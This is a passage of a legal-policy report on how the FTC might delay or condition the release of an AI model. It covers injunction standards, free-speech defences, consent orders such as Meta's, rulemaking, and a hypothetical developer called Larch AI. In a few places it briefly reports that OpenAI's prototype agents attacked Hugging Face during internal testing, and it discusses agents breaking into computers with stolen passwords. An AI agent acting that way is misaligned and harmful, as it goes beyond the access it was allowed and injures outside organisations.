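The FTC can also ask the federal judge for a permanent injunction "in proper cases." Appeals courts have let it do this without bringing an administrative case since *FTC v. H.N. Singer* (1982), and it now brings most of its consumer protection suits this way. The 20-day deadline matters mainly for mergers.

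For decades the FTC also used the permanent injunction sentence in Section 13(b) to get refunds for consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that the section does not authorise monetary relief. The ruling did not affect the power to stop unlawful conduct, and it hardly matters for an unreleased model, since few customers have paid for it yet.

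### How soon is "about to"?

The leading case is *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019). Shire made Vancocin, a drug for a life-threatening gut infection. The FTC alleged that Shire flooded the Food and Drug Administration with meritless filings to delay cheaper generic versions. CA3blog's *New opinion — FTC's suit against drug maker was filed too late* quotes the court's estimate that the delay earned Shire hundreds of millions of dollars. But the filings stopped in 2012, and the FTC did not sue until nearly five years later, when Shire no longer owned the drug.

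The FTC argued that Shire still sold medicines, knew the tactic was profitable and might use it again. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the FTC. It held that Section 13(b) covers "existing or impending conduct" and that the FTC must allege specific facts showing either when it files suit. In *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?*, a note for Congress, Linebaugh (2019) described this as a threshold for suing in federal court at all. Royall, Cunningham and Riff (2019), lawyers at Gibson Dunn, pointed out that other appeals courts had implicitly let the FTC challenge past conduct, but without analysing the statute's wording.

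The judges did not say how imminent a violation must be, only that Shire's case fell far short. The Washington Legal Foundation's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019) reads the decision as requiring evidence of the defendant's near-term plans. The foundation is an advocacy group that had filed a brief against the FTC, but its reading is sensible. Shire had no known plan to repeat the tactic, unlike a company that has scheduled a launch.

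Later rulings have mostly agreed. In *FTC v. AbbVie* (2020), the Third Circuit wrote that where conduct is neither imminent nor ongoing, "there is nothing to enjoin". The Ninth Circuit had already said in 1985 that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to remedy past violations. That circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

In November 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, applied the requirement after a trial in the FTC's case against Meta. The agency had sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) quotes Boasberg's holding that the FTC "must prove a current or imminent legal violation". The agency therefore had to prove that Meta currently had monopoly power, and it could not.

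The FTC appealed. MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026) quotes the agency's argument that no other court had required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in August in support of Meta, replies that a belief is enough for the FTC to start a case, but that it needs proof to win. As of that filing, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

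The dispute matters less for an unreleased model than for an old merger, because the violation still lies ahead. But if Boasberg is right, a company could weaken a case against it by changing its plans. If an AI company responded to a lawsuit by postponing its launch indefinitely, the FTC would get its delay, but the company could argue that it was no longer about to release the model. Judges are wary of this move because a defendant could stop just long enough to end the case and then start again. The Chamber argues that the leading decisions on this point arose under other statutes.

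The FTC asked Congress in 2021 to add the words "has violated" to Section 13(b). The House passed a bill to do so, but the Senate did not. A new bill, H.R. 10003, would make the same change, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. It would let the agency go straight to court over a past incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, though the incident alone would not justify an order against the next model.

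### Launch dates, test results and marketing copy

To show that a release is about to break the law, the FTC needs evidence of when the release will happen and what will be wrong with it. The best evidence of timing is a launch date in a public announcement, a customer contract or an internal calendar. A model still in training, with no launch date, is probably not close enough to release. AI companies often announce a model on the day they release it, so the FTC would usually have to find the date in the company's files.

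An advertisement that executives have approved and booked is strong evidence of what a company is about to tell customers. A draft is weaker evidence, because the company can say its lawyers would have corrected it.

Test results can show that a safety claim is false or that injury is likely. They are most useful if the company tested the version it plans to sell, with the software customers will get. A company would object to results from a prototype that ran without its usual software and instructions, as OpenAI's prototype did in the Hugging Face incident.

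The FTC needs evidence of a planned launch together with an alarming test result or a false claim. A launch date alone shows only that a company is about to sell something. If there is an alarming result but no launch date, it may just mean that the tests are working. The most damaging document would be a message in which an executive acknowledged the bad result and told staff to launch on Monday anyway, because it would show that the company was unlikely to fix the problem in time.

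### How a judge weighs the request

A private company that wants a preliminary injunction normally has to meet a four-part test. The Federalist Society's *Starbucks v. McKinney* lists the parts: the company is likely to win, it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of equities favours it, and the order is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit has been more lenient towards the FTC since *FTC v. Warner Communications* (1984). The agency does not have to show irreparable harm. On the merits, it has to raise questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserve thorough investigation. In *FTC v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), Judge Collins applied this test to Microsoft's purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard, and the FTC still lost. The FTC had argued that conflicting evidence necessarily raised a serious question. Collins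 disagreed, writing that a preliminary injunction remains "an extraordinary and drastic remedy" that the agency has to justify.

Even this test may be too lenient after *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). The National Labor Relations Board had won a court order requiring Starbucks to rehire workers who were trying to form a union. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024) reports that the justices ruled 8–1 that the board had to meet the same four-part test as anyone else, because nothing in the labour statute overcame the presumption that this test applies.

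Four days after the ruling, Microsoft told the Ninth Circuit that the decision undercut the FTC's case against it, according to *Microsoft Says Starbucks Ruling Hurts FTC's Activision Case* (Foretek, 2024). That August, the fashion groups Tapestry and Capri, which wanted to merge, argued that the FTC now had to make a "clear showing" that it was likely to win. The FTC replied that the decision "did not overturn five decades of precedent" on a different statute, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Spars With Tapestry, Capri Over Legal Test for Merger Freeze*.

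The wording gives each side some support. The labour statute allows relief that is "just and proper", which gives judges little guidance. Section 13(b) has its own test, which does not mention irreparable harm, so Congress may well have meant to replace the usual one. But JD Supra notes that Section 13(b), unlike the labour statute, expressly mentions the likelihood of ultimate success. That is hard to reconcile with granting the FTC an injunction for raising serious questions. If the Supreme Court takes up the issue, a reasonable guess is that the FTC will still not have to prove irreparable harm but will have to show that it is likely to win.

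The Ninth Circuit applied its old test in the Microsoft case and did not mention *Starbucks* when it set out the standard. This is only weak evidence that the old test survives, because the FTC lost under it, so the judges did not need to consider a stricter one. A careful FTC lawyer would prepare to meet the stricter test.

The choice of test would matter little in a straightforward deception case. It would matter a great deal in an unfairness case, because a disputed forecast of injuries may well raise a serious question without making the FTC likely to win.

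A judge weighing the equities would also consider the consequences of waiting. The case for acting early is much stronger if the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because no later order could retrieve the downloaded copies. But the judge would also have to consider the people who would benefit from the model, as well as the company's profits.

The FTC can sue wherever a company does business, which for the maker of a popular chatbot probably means anywhere in the country. It could therefore avoid the Third Circuit and sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit's test is easier to meet.

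### Why mergers are easier to stop

The FTC's experience of stopping things before they happen comes mainly from mergers. Since the 1970s, companies planning a large deal have had to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. The rule now covers deals above roughly $130 million, with some exceptions. If either agency asks for more information, the companies generally have to wait until 30 days after they have supplied it. They can be fined more than $50,000 a day for closing the deal early.

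Microsoft announced its purchase of Activision on 18 January 2022 and notified the FTC on 1 February. According to Collins, the FTC's investigation involved nearly three million documents and 15 hearings before it filed an administrative complaint that December. The FTC asked a federal court for an injunction on 12 June 2023, 16 months after Microsoft notified it of the deal. The judge held a five-day hearing and ruled against the FTC on 10 July, eight days before the companies planned to close.

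An AI company does not have to notify the FTC before a release, wait for a reply or hand over its test results. The agency may learn about a launch from an announcement, a whistleblower or documents it has already demanded, as it has from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it isn't investigating the company, it will probably find out when customers do. Ferguson might hear sooner through the Super Intelligence Force, but companies have no legal duty to report their launch plans to the force.

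Merger law is also better suited to acting on predicted harm. The Clayton Act of 1914 (unrelated to Jay Clayton) forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, and the FTC only has to show a reasonable probability of that effect. Under Section 5's unfairness test, the FTC has to show more, and the harm must be weighed against the model's benefits. Congress could require AI companies to give notice and wait before releasing a model, but unless it also changed the test, the FTC would still have to meet the harder one to block the release.

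### How fast courts have acted

In the recent cases listed in the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), judges often issued a temporary order within a day, but the time until a preliminary injunction varied widely.

| Case | FTC sued | Temporary order | Preliminary injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting Business Consultants (mortgage assistance) | 26 May 2026 | Next day | 10 days after suit |
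| Accelerated Debt Settlement (debt relief) | 14 July 2025 | Same day | 25 days after suit |
| American Tax Service (tax debt relief) | 6 October 2025 | Next day | 45 days after suit |
| Edwards Lifesciences (medical device merger) | 6 August 2025 | Next day | 156 days after suit |

In the three faster cases, the FTC accused financial services businesses of deceiving existing customers. Edwards and the company it wanted to buy contested the case at a hearing in November and filed further arguments in December. A large AI company would probably fight as hard as Edwards did, and the judge would have to learn how to interpret its safety tests. Five months is a very long time in AI. Much of the delay could therefore come from the temporary order, especially if the company agreed, as merger defendants commonly do, to delay the release while both sides prepared.

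### Larch AI goes to court

Suppose the FTC is already investigating Larch AI, the invented company that advertises outside safety testing but has skipped it for its new model. The agency has the advertisement, the memo predicting injuries and proof that no laboratory tested the model. Larch could then face the following timeline.

- **Monday 1 February 2027:** Larch tells customers that it will launch the model on 1 March.
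- **Friday 12 February:** The commissioners vote to sue.
- **Tuesday 16 February:** The FTC files suit in San Francisco and asks for temporary, preliminary and permanent orders.
- **Friday 19 February:** The judge hears both sides and temporarily forbids the launch for 14 days.
- **Friday 5 March:** The judge extends the order for another 14 days so that testing experts can give evidence.
- **Friday 19 March:** The judge rules on the preliminary injunction.

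If the FTC had planned to take the case to its own administrative judge instead of seeking a permanent injunction, it would have had to file its complaint there by 11 March.

The FTC can go from the announcement to a vote in eleven days only because it already has the evidence. If it had first heard of Larch on 1 February, it could have demanded the documents the next day and still been negotiating over them at launch. It could have sued later, but by then 10 million people might have been using the model.

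Larch could also end the deception by correcting its advertising on Monday 22 February, and then ask the judge to lift the order. If deception were the FTC's only claim, the judge might well let Larch launch on 1 March as planned, in which case the FTC would have won its case without delaying the model.

The unfairness claim could still delay the launch, because it concerns the injuries as well as the advertisement. Larch could fight it, but a full trial would probably be months away. In the FTC's suit to stop the German company Henkel from buying a paint business, for example, the trial was scheduled for seven months after the complaint. The safety test Larch skipped takes only six weeks. If Larch began the test on 22 February, it would finish on 5 April, five weeks after the planned launch. Its lawyers would probably advise it to run the test and settle.

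### What an order could cover

Section 13(b) lets the FTC sue to stop "any such act or practice", meaning the violation it has described, so the order has to match that violation. A false claim justifies an order to stop making the claim. If the danger came from one feature, such as an agent's ability to log in to outside websites, the judge could let the company sell the model without that feature. A ban on all sales would make sense only if the FTC showed that nothing narrower would prevent the injury.

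The judge also must tell the company exactly what it may not do. An order not to release "an unsafe model" would be too vague to enforce. It would be much clearer to bar the release of a named model until a named laboratory had completed a specified test. The FTC would want the order to cover modified versions too. Otherwise, the company could retrain the model slightly and sell it under another name.

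An order against internal use would be much harder to get, because the model has no customers yet. If internal testing injured outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a judge might order the company to isolate the test environment properly, but the company could keep using the model inside it. The company would also have to run the model for any safety tests a judge required before release.

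### Looking for a precedent

The FTC is not known to have stopped a consumer product before its first sale. *FTC v. CyberSpy Software* (2008) is a fairly close match, although the product was already on the market. CyberSpy sold RemoteSpy, a program that secretly recorded what people typed on their computers, and told customers how to disguise it as an innocent file. A federal judge in Florida temporarily halted sales at the FTC's request, but a 2010 settlement let the company go on selling the program with restrictions.

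The FTC's 2011 case against FrostWire, a maker of file-sharing software, involved a prediction about a design, but again the app was already available. The agency alleged that the default settings of FrostWire's Android app were likely to make people share private photos and videos without realising it. FrostWire settled and agreed to change the settings.

The words "about to violate" plainly allow the FTC to act early, even without a precedent. The agency usually learns about bad products from the people who bought them, so it has rarely had reason to sue before the first sale. But judges like to follow earlier cases. The first judge asked to block an AI model would have to rely on cases about mergers and existing products, and would probably want stronger evidence than usual.

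### The free speech defence

An AI company would almost certainly argue that blocking its model violates the First Amendment. An order against releasing a chatbot would stop its words before anyone could read them. Courts call an order that forbids speech in advance a prior restraint, and they almost never allow one. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. If judges treated a model like a newspaper, the FTC would very probably lose.

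One version of the argument is that a model is speech because computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government said he needed a licence to export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was a way for programmers to express ideas and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. But the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court never reheard the case.

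*Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, and its reasoning fits AI models badly. Unlike source code, which programmers can read, a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. Researchers do publish weights so that others can study and build on them, so the free-speech argument has some force when a company plans an open release, but much less when it keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model.

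A court can restrict code because of what it does, even if the code counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court agreed that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted the program's function, not any ideas it expressed. This case would help an FTC lawyer much more than *Bernstein* would.

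A company could instead argue that it expresses itself through the model's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on social media, the Supreme Court majority said that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. An AI company also decides what its model's answers should and should not contain, by training the model to follow written guidelines. But the majority left open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform would still be expressing itself if it left the judgement to an AI tool.

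In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech, and that she was not prepared to hold that they were at that stage. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. No appeals court reviewed this reasoning before the case settled, so it is one trial judge's preliminary view. The users' right may be a company's best argument against a ban, because it does not depend on whether a machine can express anything. A ban would stop millions of people from reading answers they had asked for.

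*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a useful recent precedent for the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted that the government was worried about data collection by a foreign adversary, which had little to do with what people said on the app. But Congress had passed that law specifically to address the danger, while the FTC would be asking a judge to find a similar power in the general words of Section 5.

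A company might also accuse the FTC of punishing it for its opinions, as Media Matters did. In that case, the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and called for an investigation of advertiser boycotts before he became chairman. His warnings about rogue AI would do much less to support such a claim by an AI company, since they are about safety.

### A product or a misleading claim

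The FTC's simplest reply is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The Supreme Court said so in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), and added that the usual rule against prior restraints might not apply to commercial speech. An order that stopped Larch from advertising a test it had skipped would raise little First Amendment difficulty. But this reply doesn't justify blocking the model once Larch stops running the advertisement.

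Judges also check that the FTC's orders are no broader than necessary. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed that a pomegranate juice company had made misleading health claims. The FTC's order required at least two clinical trials before the company could make certain claims about disease. The court said one was enough, partly because a stricter rule could keep truthful information from consumers. By the same logic, if one laboratory test would make Larch's claim true, a court probably would not require three.

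To block the model itself, the FTC would argue that it was regulating a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit had to decide when information counts as a product. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants after eating them. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product for which the publisher could be strictly liable. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that faulty software, like the charts, might be treated as a product.

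A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia in some ways, though it answers each person individually and may do so for months. An agent that breaks into a computer is much more like faulty software. So the FTC would find it easier to defend an order about what agents do than one about what chatbots say. A judge would not need to consider anyone's opinions to require a company to stop its agents from using stolen passwords. But an order to hold back a chatbot until it gave better answers about vaccines would look like censorship, even if its existing answers were dangerous.

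The free speech defence could also affect the test for a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit lets the FTC win one by raising serious questions about whether a company is breaking the law. That is a reasonable basis for delaying a merger, but judges are very reluctant to silence someone before deciding whether the speech is unlawful. If the court accepted that a model's answers were speech, it would probably want the FTC to show that it was likely to win the case, whatever *Starbucks* means for other cases.

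This is a particular problem for models that anyone can download. A court has the most need to stop these models before release, but putting a file online for everyone to study and use is also the kind of release most like publishing a book.

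## Conditions on release in FTC orders and rules

The FTC can also act without first going to court, by bringing a case before its own judge, negotiating a settlement or writing a rule. A contested case or a rule takes too long to stop a launch weeks away. But a settlement can cover products the company has not yet built. In 2023 the FTC tried to change its settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, so that the company could not launch anything new without an outside assessor's approval.

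### A trial inside the agency

An administrative case starts when the commissioners vote to issue a complaint. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the agency's lawyers then present their evidence to an administrative law judge, who either dismisses the case or recommends a cease-and-desist order against the practice. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who make the final decision, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. An order generally takes effect 60 days after the company receives it, unless the Commission or a court suspends it.

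This process is poorly suited to stopping an unreleased model. Section 5 lets the Commission issue a complaint against a company that "has been or is using" an unlawful practice. Unlike Section 13(b), it does not mention companies that are about to break the law. The FTC could therefore issue a complaint over an advertisement that was already running, but probably not over a launch that hadn't happened. The administrative judge also can't make the company delay a release while the case goes on, so the FTC would have to ask a federal court to do that.

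Under FTC rules, the hearing normally begins eight months after the complaint, and the case can last much longer. In March 2022 the FTC accused Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, of advertising tax software as free when most taxpayers couldn't use it for free. On 28 March, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026), it first asked a federal judge for a preliminary injunction. The judge refused. The Commission issued its own decision on 22 January 2024, almost 22 months after the complaint. If the FTC had taken Larch AI, the invented company, to its own judge on 12 February 2027 and moved at the same speed, the Commission would have ruled in December 2028, about 21 months after Larch's planned launch on 1 March 2027.

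Intuit won its appeal, which took another 26 months. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit that claims of deceptive advertising closely resemble common law claims of fraud and deceit, so the Constitution reserves them for federal courts. The court threw out the 20-year order, which had restricted how Intuit could advertise anything as free.

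The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A national AI company could appeal there and cite *Intuit*. That ruling concerned only deceptive advertising, so the FTC could still try an unfairness case before its own judge. It would argue that unfairness, which requires weighing injuries against benefits, has no close common law precursor. That may be right, but unfairness is also harder to prove than deception.

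### Attacking the process early

A company no longer has to wait for the end of an administrative case to argue that the process is unconstitutional. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the FTC was challenging the purchase of a rival by Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns. Axon objected that the agency acted as both prosecutor and judge, and that the law protected its administrative judges too strongly from dismissal. The Supreme Court unanimously let Axon raise these objections directly in a federal district court, reasoning that going through an unlawful proceeding is itself an injury that a later appeal cannot undo. The justices didn't decide whether Axon was right, and the FTC dropped the merger case in October 2023.

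*Axon* covers objections to the agency's structure, so a company can't use it to argue, before the case is over, that the FTC has misread its safety tests.

An early lawsuit doesn't automatically halt the agency's case either. In November 2023, Meta sued on several constitutional grounds to stop the FTC from changing its privacy order (*Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*). The judge refused to block the proceeding in March 2024. The FTC's litigation report of June 2026 lists the lawsuit as still unresolved, after a year on hold at Meta's request. An AI company with good lawyers could expect to litigate against the FTC for at least as long.

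### How a settlement can bind future products

A company that settles an administrative case signs a consent agreement, in which it can deny breaking the law but gives up its right to appeal. The Commission usually takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final. These orders typically last 20 years, so an order that an AI developer signed in 2027 would still apply to whatever it was selling in 2046.

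An order can also extend beyond the original violation to similar practices and other products. After a contested case, its terms must be reasonably related to the violation. A settlement can go further because the company has agreed to it. A judge might hesitate to make Larch pay for outside testing of every model it develops for two decades, but Larch could accept this to end the case.

A company that faces neither a fine nor a large refund may prefer to fight a demand for 20 years of testing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to be under an FTC order. The agency has also had fewer ways to get refunds since *AMG*. It had been working around that decision by winning an administrative case first and then suing for consumers' money under Section 19 of the Act. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication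 of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Intuit ruling largely removes the first step for deceptive advertising. A company that is trying to sell shares, however, might accept extensive conditions to end an investigation.

Some AI developers are already under FTC orders, though these are about privacy. Google's 2011 settlement over Buzz, due to last until 2031, requires a programme that addresses privacy risks in new and existing products, and Meta's order goes further.

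### Facebook's reviews before launch

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that the company would pay $5 billion for breaking it. Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020. Under the new terms, Facebook must review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy risks before introducing it, and must document what it decides to do about them. Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying.

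This condition applies before release and is the closest thing to a release condition that the FTC has put into force against a large technology company. But Facebook carries out the reviews itself and doesn't need the FTC's approval to launch, though an independent assessor evaluates the privacy programme as a whole. The reviews also cover only privacy, so a model that was very good at breaking into computers could easily pass one.

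The FTC got this far more than eight years after its first complaint in 2011. It also had unusual leverage, because Facebook had broken an existing order and could be fined for it. Meta (2024) told the Commission that the settlement gave the agency relief it could not have won in litigation. Meta had an interest in saying so, since it was trying to stop the FTC from demanding more, but it is probably right about some of the terms.

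### The proposal to pause Meta's launches

On 3 May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the 2020 order and of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. The commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the process.

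This is the best precedent for what Clayton agreed to on television. The restriction would have applied before release, and somebody outside the company could have withheld permission. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* noted that it was also remarkably broad. Permission would have depended on the whole programme, so a fault in Messenger Kids could have delayed an unrelated AI model. An assessor might also have been very reluctant to sign a statement that a company with billions of users had no material weaknesses.

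The FTC described the circumstances as "extremely rare" in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to begin the process, but even he had doubts about part of the proposal. He wrote that a change to an order must be connected to the original order and to the later violations. By that standard, the FTC would struggle to turn Meta's privacy order into a general order on AI safety.

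The pause has never taken effect. Meta asked Judge Kelly to stop the FTC, arguing that only a federal court could change the settlement. He ruled in November 2023 that he had no continuing authority over that part of the settlement. The FTC then decided that it had the power to modify consent orders, subject to the outcome in court. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reported that the appeals court disagreed with Kelly in May 2025 and sent the case back to him.

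The Trump administration has kept defending that power, although the proposal came from the previous leadership. In April it argued that Meta settled knowing that the law "allows the Commission to modify its own administrative order", according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November a lawyer for Meta returned to the judge and argued that his court has exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

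Three and a half years after proposing the pause, the FTC was still arguing with Meta about who may decide on it. Meta launched the social network Threads and the AI model Llama 2 within three months of the proposal.

### Bans and deleted models

In other cases the FTC has banned a technology or made a company destroy it, but only after it was in use. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition carelessly in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The system compared shoppers with pictures of suspected shoplifters and often matched the wrong person. After one false match, staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

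The ban came after the harm, and more than three years after Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system. But the settlement also required Rite Aid to assess the risks of any similar system it wanted to use after the ban, and to test its accuracy before deploying it. The FTC could include the same requirements in an order against an AI developer. In Rite Aid's case, however, the FTC had evidence from eight years of real use, which it would not have for a new model.

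The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and used their photos to develop the technology. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, the company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those photos. The government also alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data without their parents' permission through Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. Under a March 2022 settlement, WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

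Both apps were already public, but deletion could also stop a release if a developer had trained its next model on conversations it had promised to keep private. The developer would lose a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and would have to start again with different data. But the FTC required deletion in these cases because the companies had obtained or used the data wrongly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a dangerous model trained on data the company was entitled to use.

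The FTC's more recent AI settlements mostly restrict what companies say. DiResta describes the order against Workado as forbidding false or unsupported claims. FBA Machine, which sold online shops supposedly run with AI-powered software, did accept a permanent ban on selling business opportunities, but the FTC had accused it of defrauding customers of more than $15 million.

### An order against Larch AI

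A settlement with Larch could combine Facebook's reviews with the testing from the Rite Aid order. Larch might agree to do the following for 20 years:

- Have an independent laboratory test every new model, and every major update, for a list of named dangers.
- Send the laboratory's report to the FTC at least 30 days before launch.
- Hold back any model that fails until it passes a second test.
- Keep its test records and report serious incidents.

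The 30 days' notice would let the FTC ask a judge to enforce the order before the model was released. To launch on 1 March, Larch would have to deliver the report by 30 January. If on 1 February it announced the launch without having sent the report, it would already be in breach. Without the notice requirement, Larch would break the order only when it launched an untested model.

The FTC already uses notice requirements in competition cases. One order required the convenience store chain 7-Eleven to tell the agency before buying certain fuel outlets. The FTC sued in December 2023, alleging that 7-Eleven had bought one without giving notice, and the case ended with a civil penalty two years later. The notice requirement gave the FTC grounds to sue, but it didn't prevent the purchase.

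Only a federal court can impose the penalty for breaking an order. The FTC set the maximum at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and adjusts the figure for inflation. If a company keeps disobeying, each day counts as a separate violation. Suppose Larch launched on schedule and ran the six-week test afterwards. Counting by the day, the most it could owe is

$$42 \times \$53{,}088 \approx \$2.2 \text{ million}.$$

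The test costs $5 million, so a fine on this scale would be a poor deterrent. The FTC would want to count each of the 10 million users as a violation, which gives a maximum of about $531 billion, but no judge would impose that much. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), an appeals court agreed that each of nearly 18 million misleading letters was a separate violation, but the total penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter. The size of the fine is therefore hard to predict, and Larch would probably worry more about a judge's power to order it to comply.

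The FTC would also need someone technically competent to check the laboratory's work. Facebook's assessor identified gaps in the company's programme, which is partly why the FTC reopened the order. An assessor of AI models would have a harder job, because experts disagree about which tests predict dangerous behaviour. If an order named today's tests, it would be easy to enforce but might be useless by 2030. Requiring "adequate" tests instead would make the order more adaptable, though a court might find it too vague.

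A 20-year order may not last 20 years. The AI Action Plan also told the FTC to seek to change or cancel existing orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and the commissioners cancelled Rytr's order themselves. A court order is harder to cancel. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree with TikTok. Conditions on Larch's models would therefore be more likely to survive a change of leadership if they were in a court order.

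### A rule for every developer

An order binds only the company that receives it. To require testing from all developers without a new law from Congress, the FTC would have to write a rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets it define unfair or deceptive practices. A company that knowingly breaks such a rule can be fined for a first offence. An injunction would also be much easier to get, because the FTC could show that a launch was about to break a specific rule instead of proving that the launch was unfair.

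Congress deliberately made the process slow. The FTC first publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and invites comments. Before it proposes a rule, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". If the rule would have large economic effects, the FTC must also publish a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. Interested parties can then ask for a hearing, with limited rights to cross-examine witnesses. Opponents can challenge the final rule in an appeals court.

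The law professor Jeffrey Lubbers calculated in 2015 that rules made this way took an average of about five and a half years. The FTC has sometimes been faster. It finished a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies in a little over two years, but few people were likely to oppose that rule. At those speeds, if the FTC began work on an AI testing rule in January 2027, it might finish between early 2029 and the middle of 2032.

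A procedural mistake can force the FTC to restart a rulemaking. The agency started revising its subscription rule in 2019, partly to make cancelling easier, and finished in October 2024. An appeals court threw out the revised rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped the preliminary analysis. In March 2026 the FTC published another advance notice.

The current leadership is also unenthusiastic about broad rules. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, described himself as "no friend to sweeping, economy-wide rules", though he supports narrow ones that rest on strong evidence and address a clear market failure. The two rulemakings he announced concern rental fees and subscriptions. A testing rule for a few of the most advanced models could be narrow enough for him, but he would want evidence that untested models injure consumers.

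A testing rule would probably not survive in court. Section 18 allows the FTC to include requirements that prevent an unfair practice, and testing before launch could be one. But the agency has to define the practice first. In *Katharine Gibbs School v. FTC* (1979), an appeals court set aside a rule on vocational schools because the FTC had listed what schools must do without specifying which of their practices were unfair. A rule that only required testing of every model would have the same defect. The FTC would have to define a practice, such as selling a model to the public without checking whether it can attack other people's computers, and then show that the practice meets the unfairness test. The major questions doctrine would be another obstacle, since the rule would cover the whole industry.

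The FTC would also have to show that releasing untested models is prevalent enough to need a rule. The leading developers already test their models before release, and they promised further controls in the accord. The more faithfully they keep that promise, the harder it becomes for the FTC to show prevalence. A serious accident with an untested model would strengthen the FTC's case, but only after that model had been released.

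## What else can hold back a model

A company can cancel its own model's launch, but the FTC has to persuade a judge to stop one. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back without any known court order. Several other parts of government have some power over AI developers. The table compares their powers with the FTC's power to sue under Section 13(b).

| Means | Who decides | Authority | Speed | Has it stopped a release? |
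|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decision | Its executives | Control of its own product | Immediate | Yes |
| Federal testing | The company | Voluntary under an executive order | Unpublished | Not publicly |
| FTC lawsuit | A federal judge | Section 13(b) | Days to months | No known case |
| Prosecution | A jury and a federal judge | Criminal law | Months or years | No known case |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Export law | Days, by letter | Not under the 2025 rule on models |
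| Defense Production Act | The president | Defence supply law | Days | Not under the 2023 order on models |
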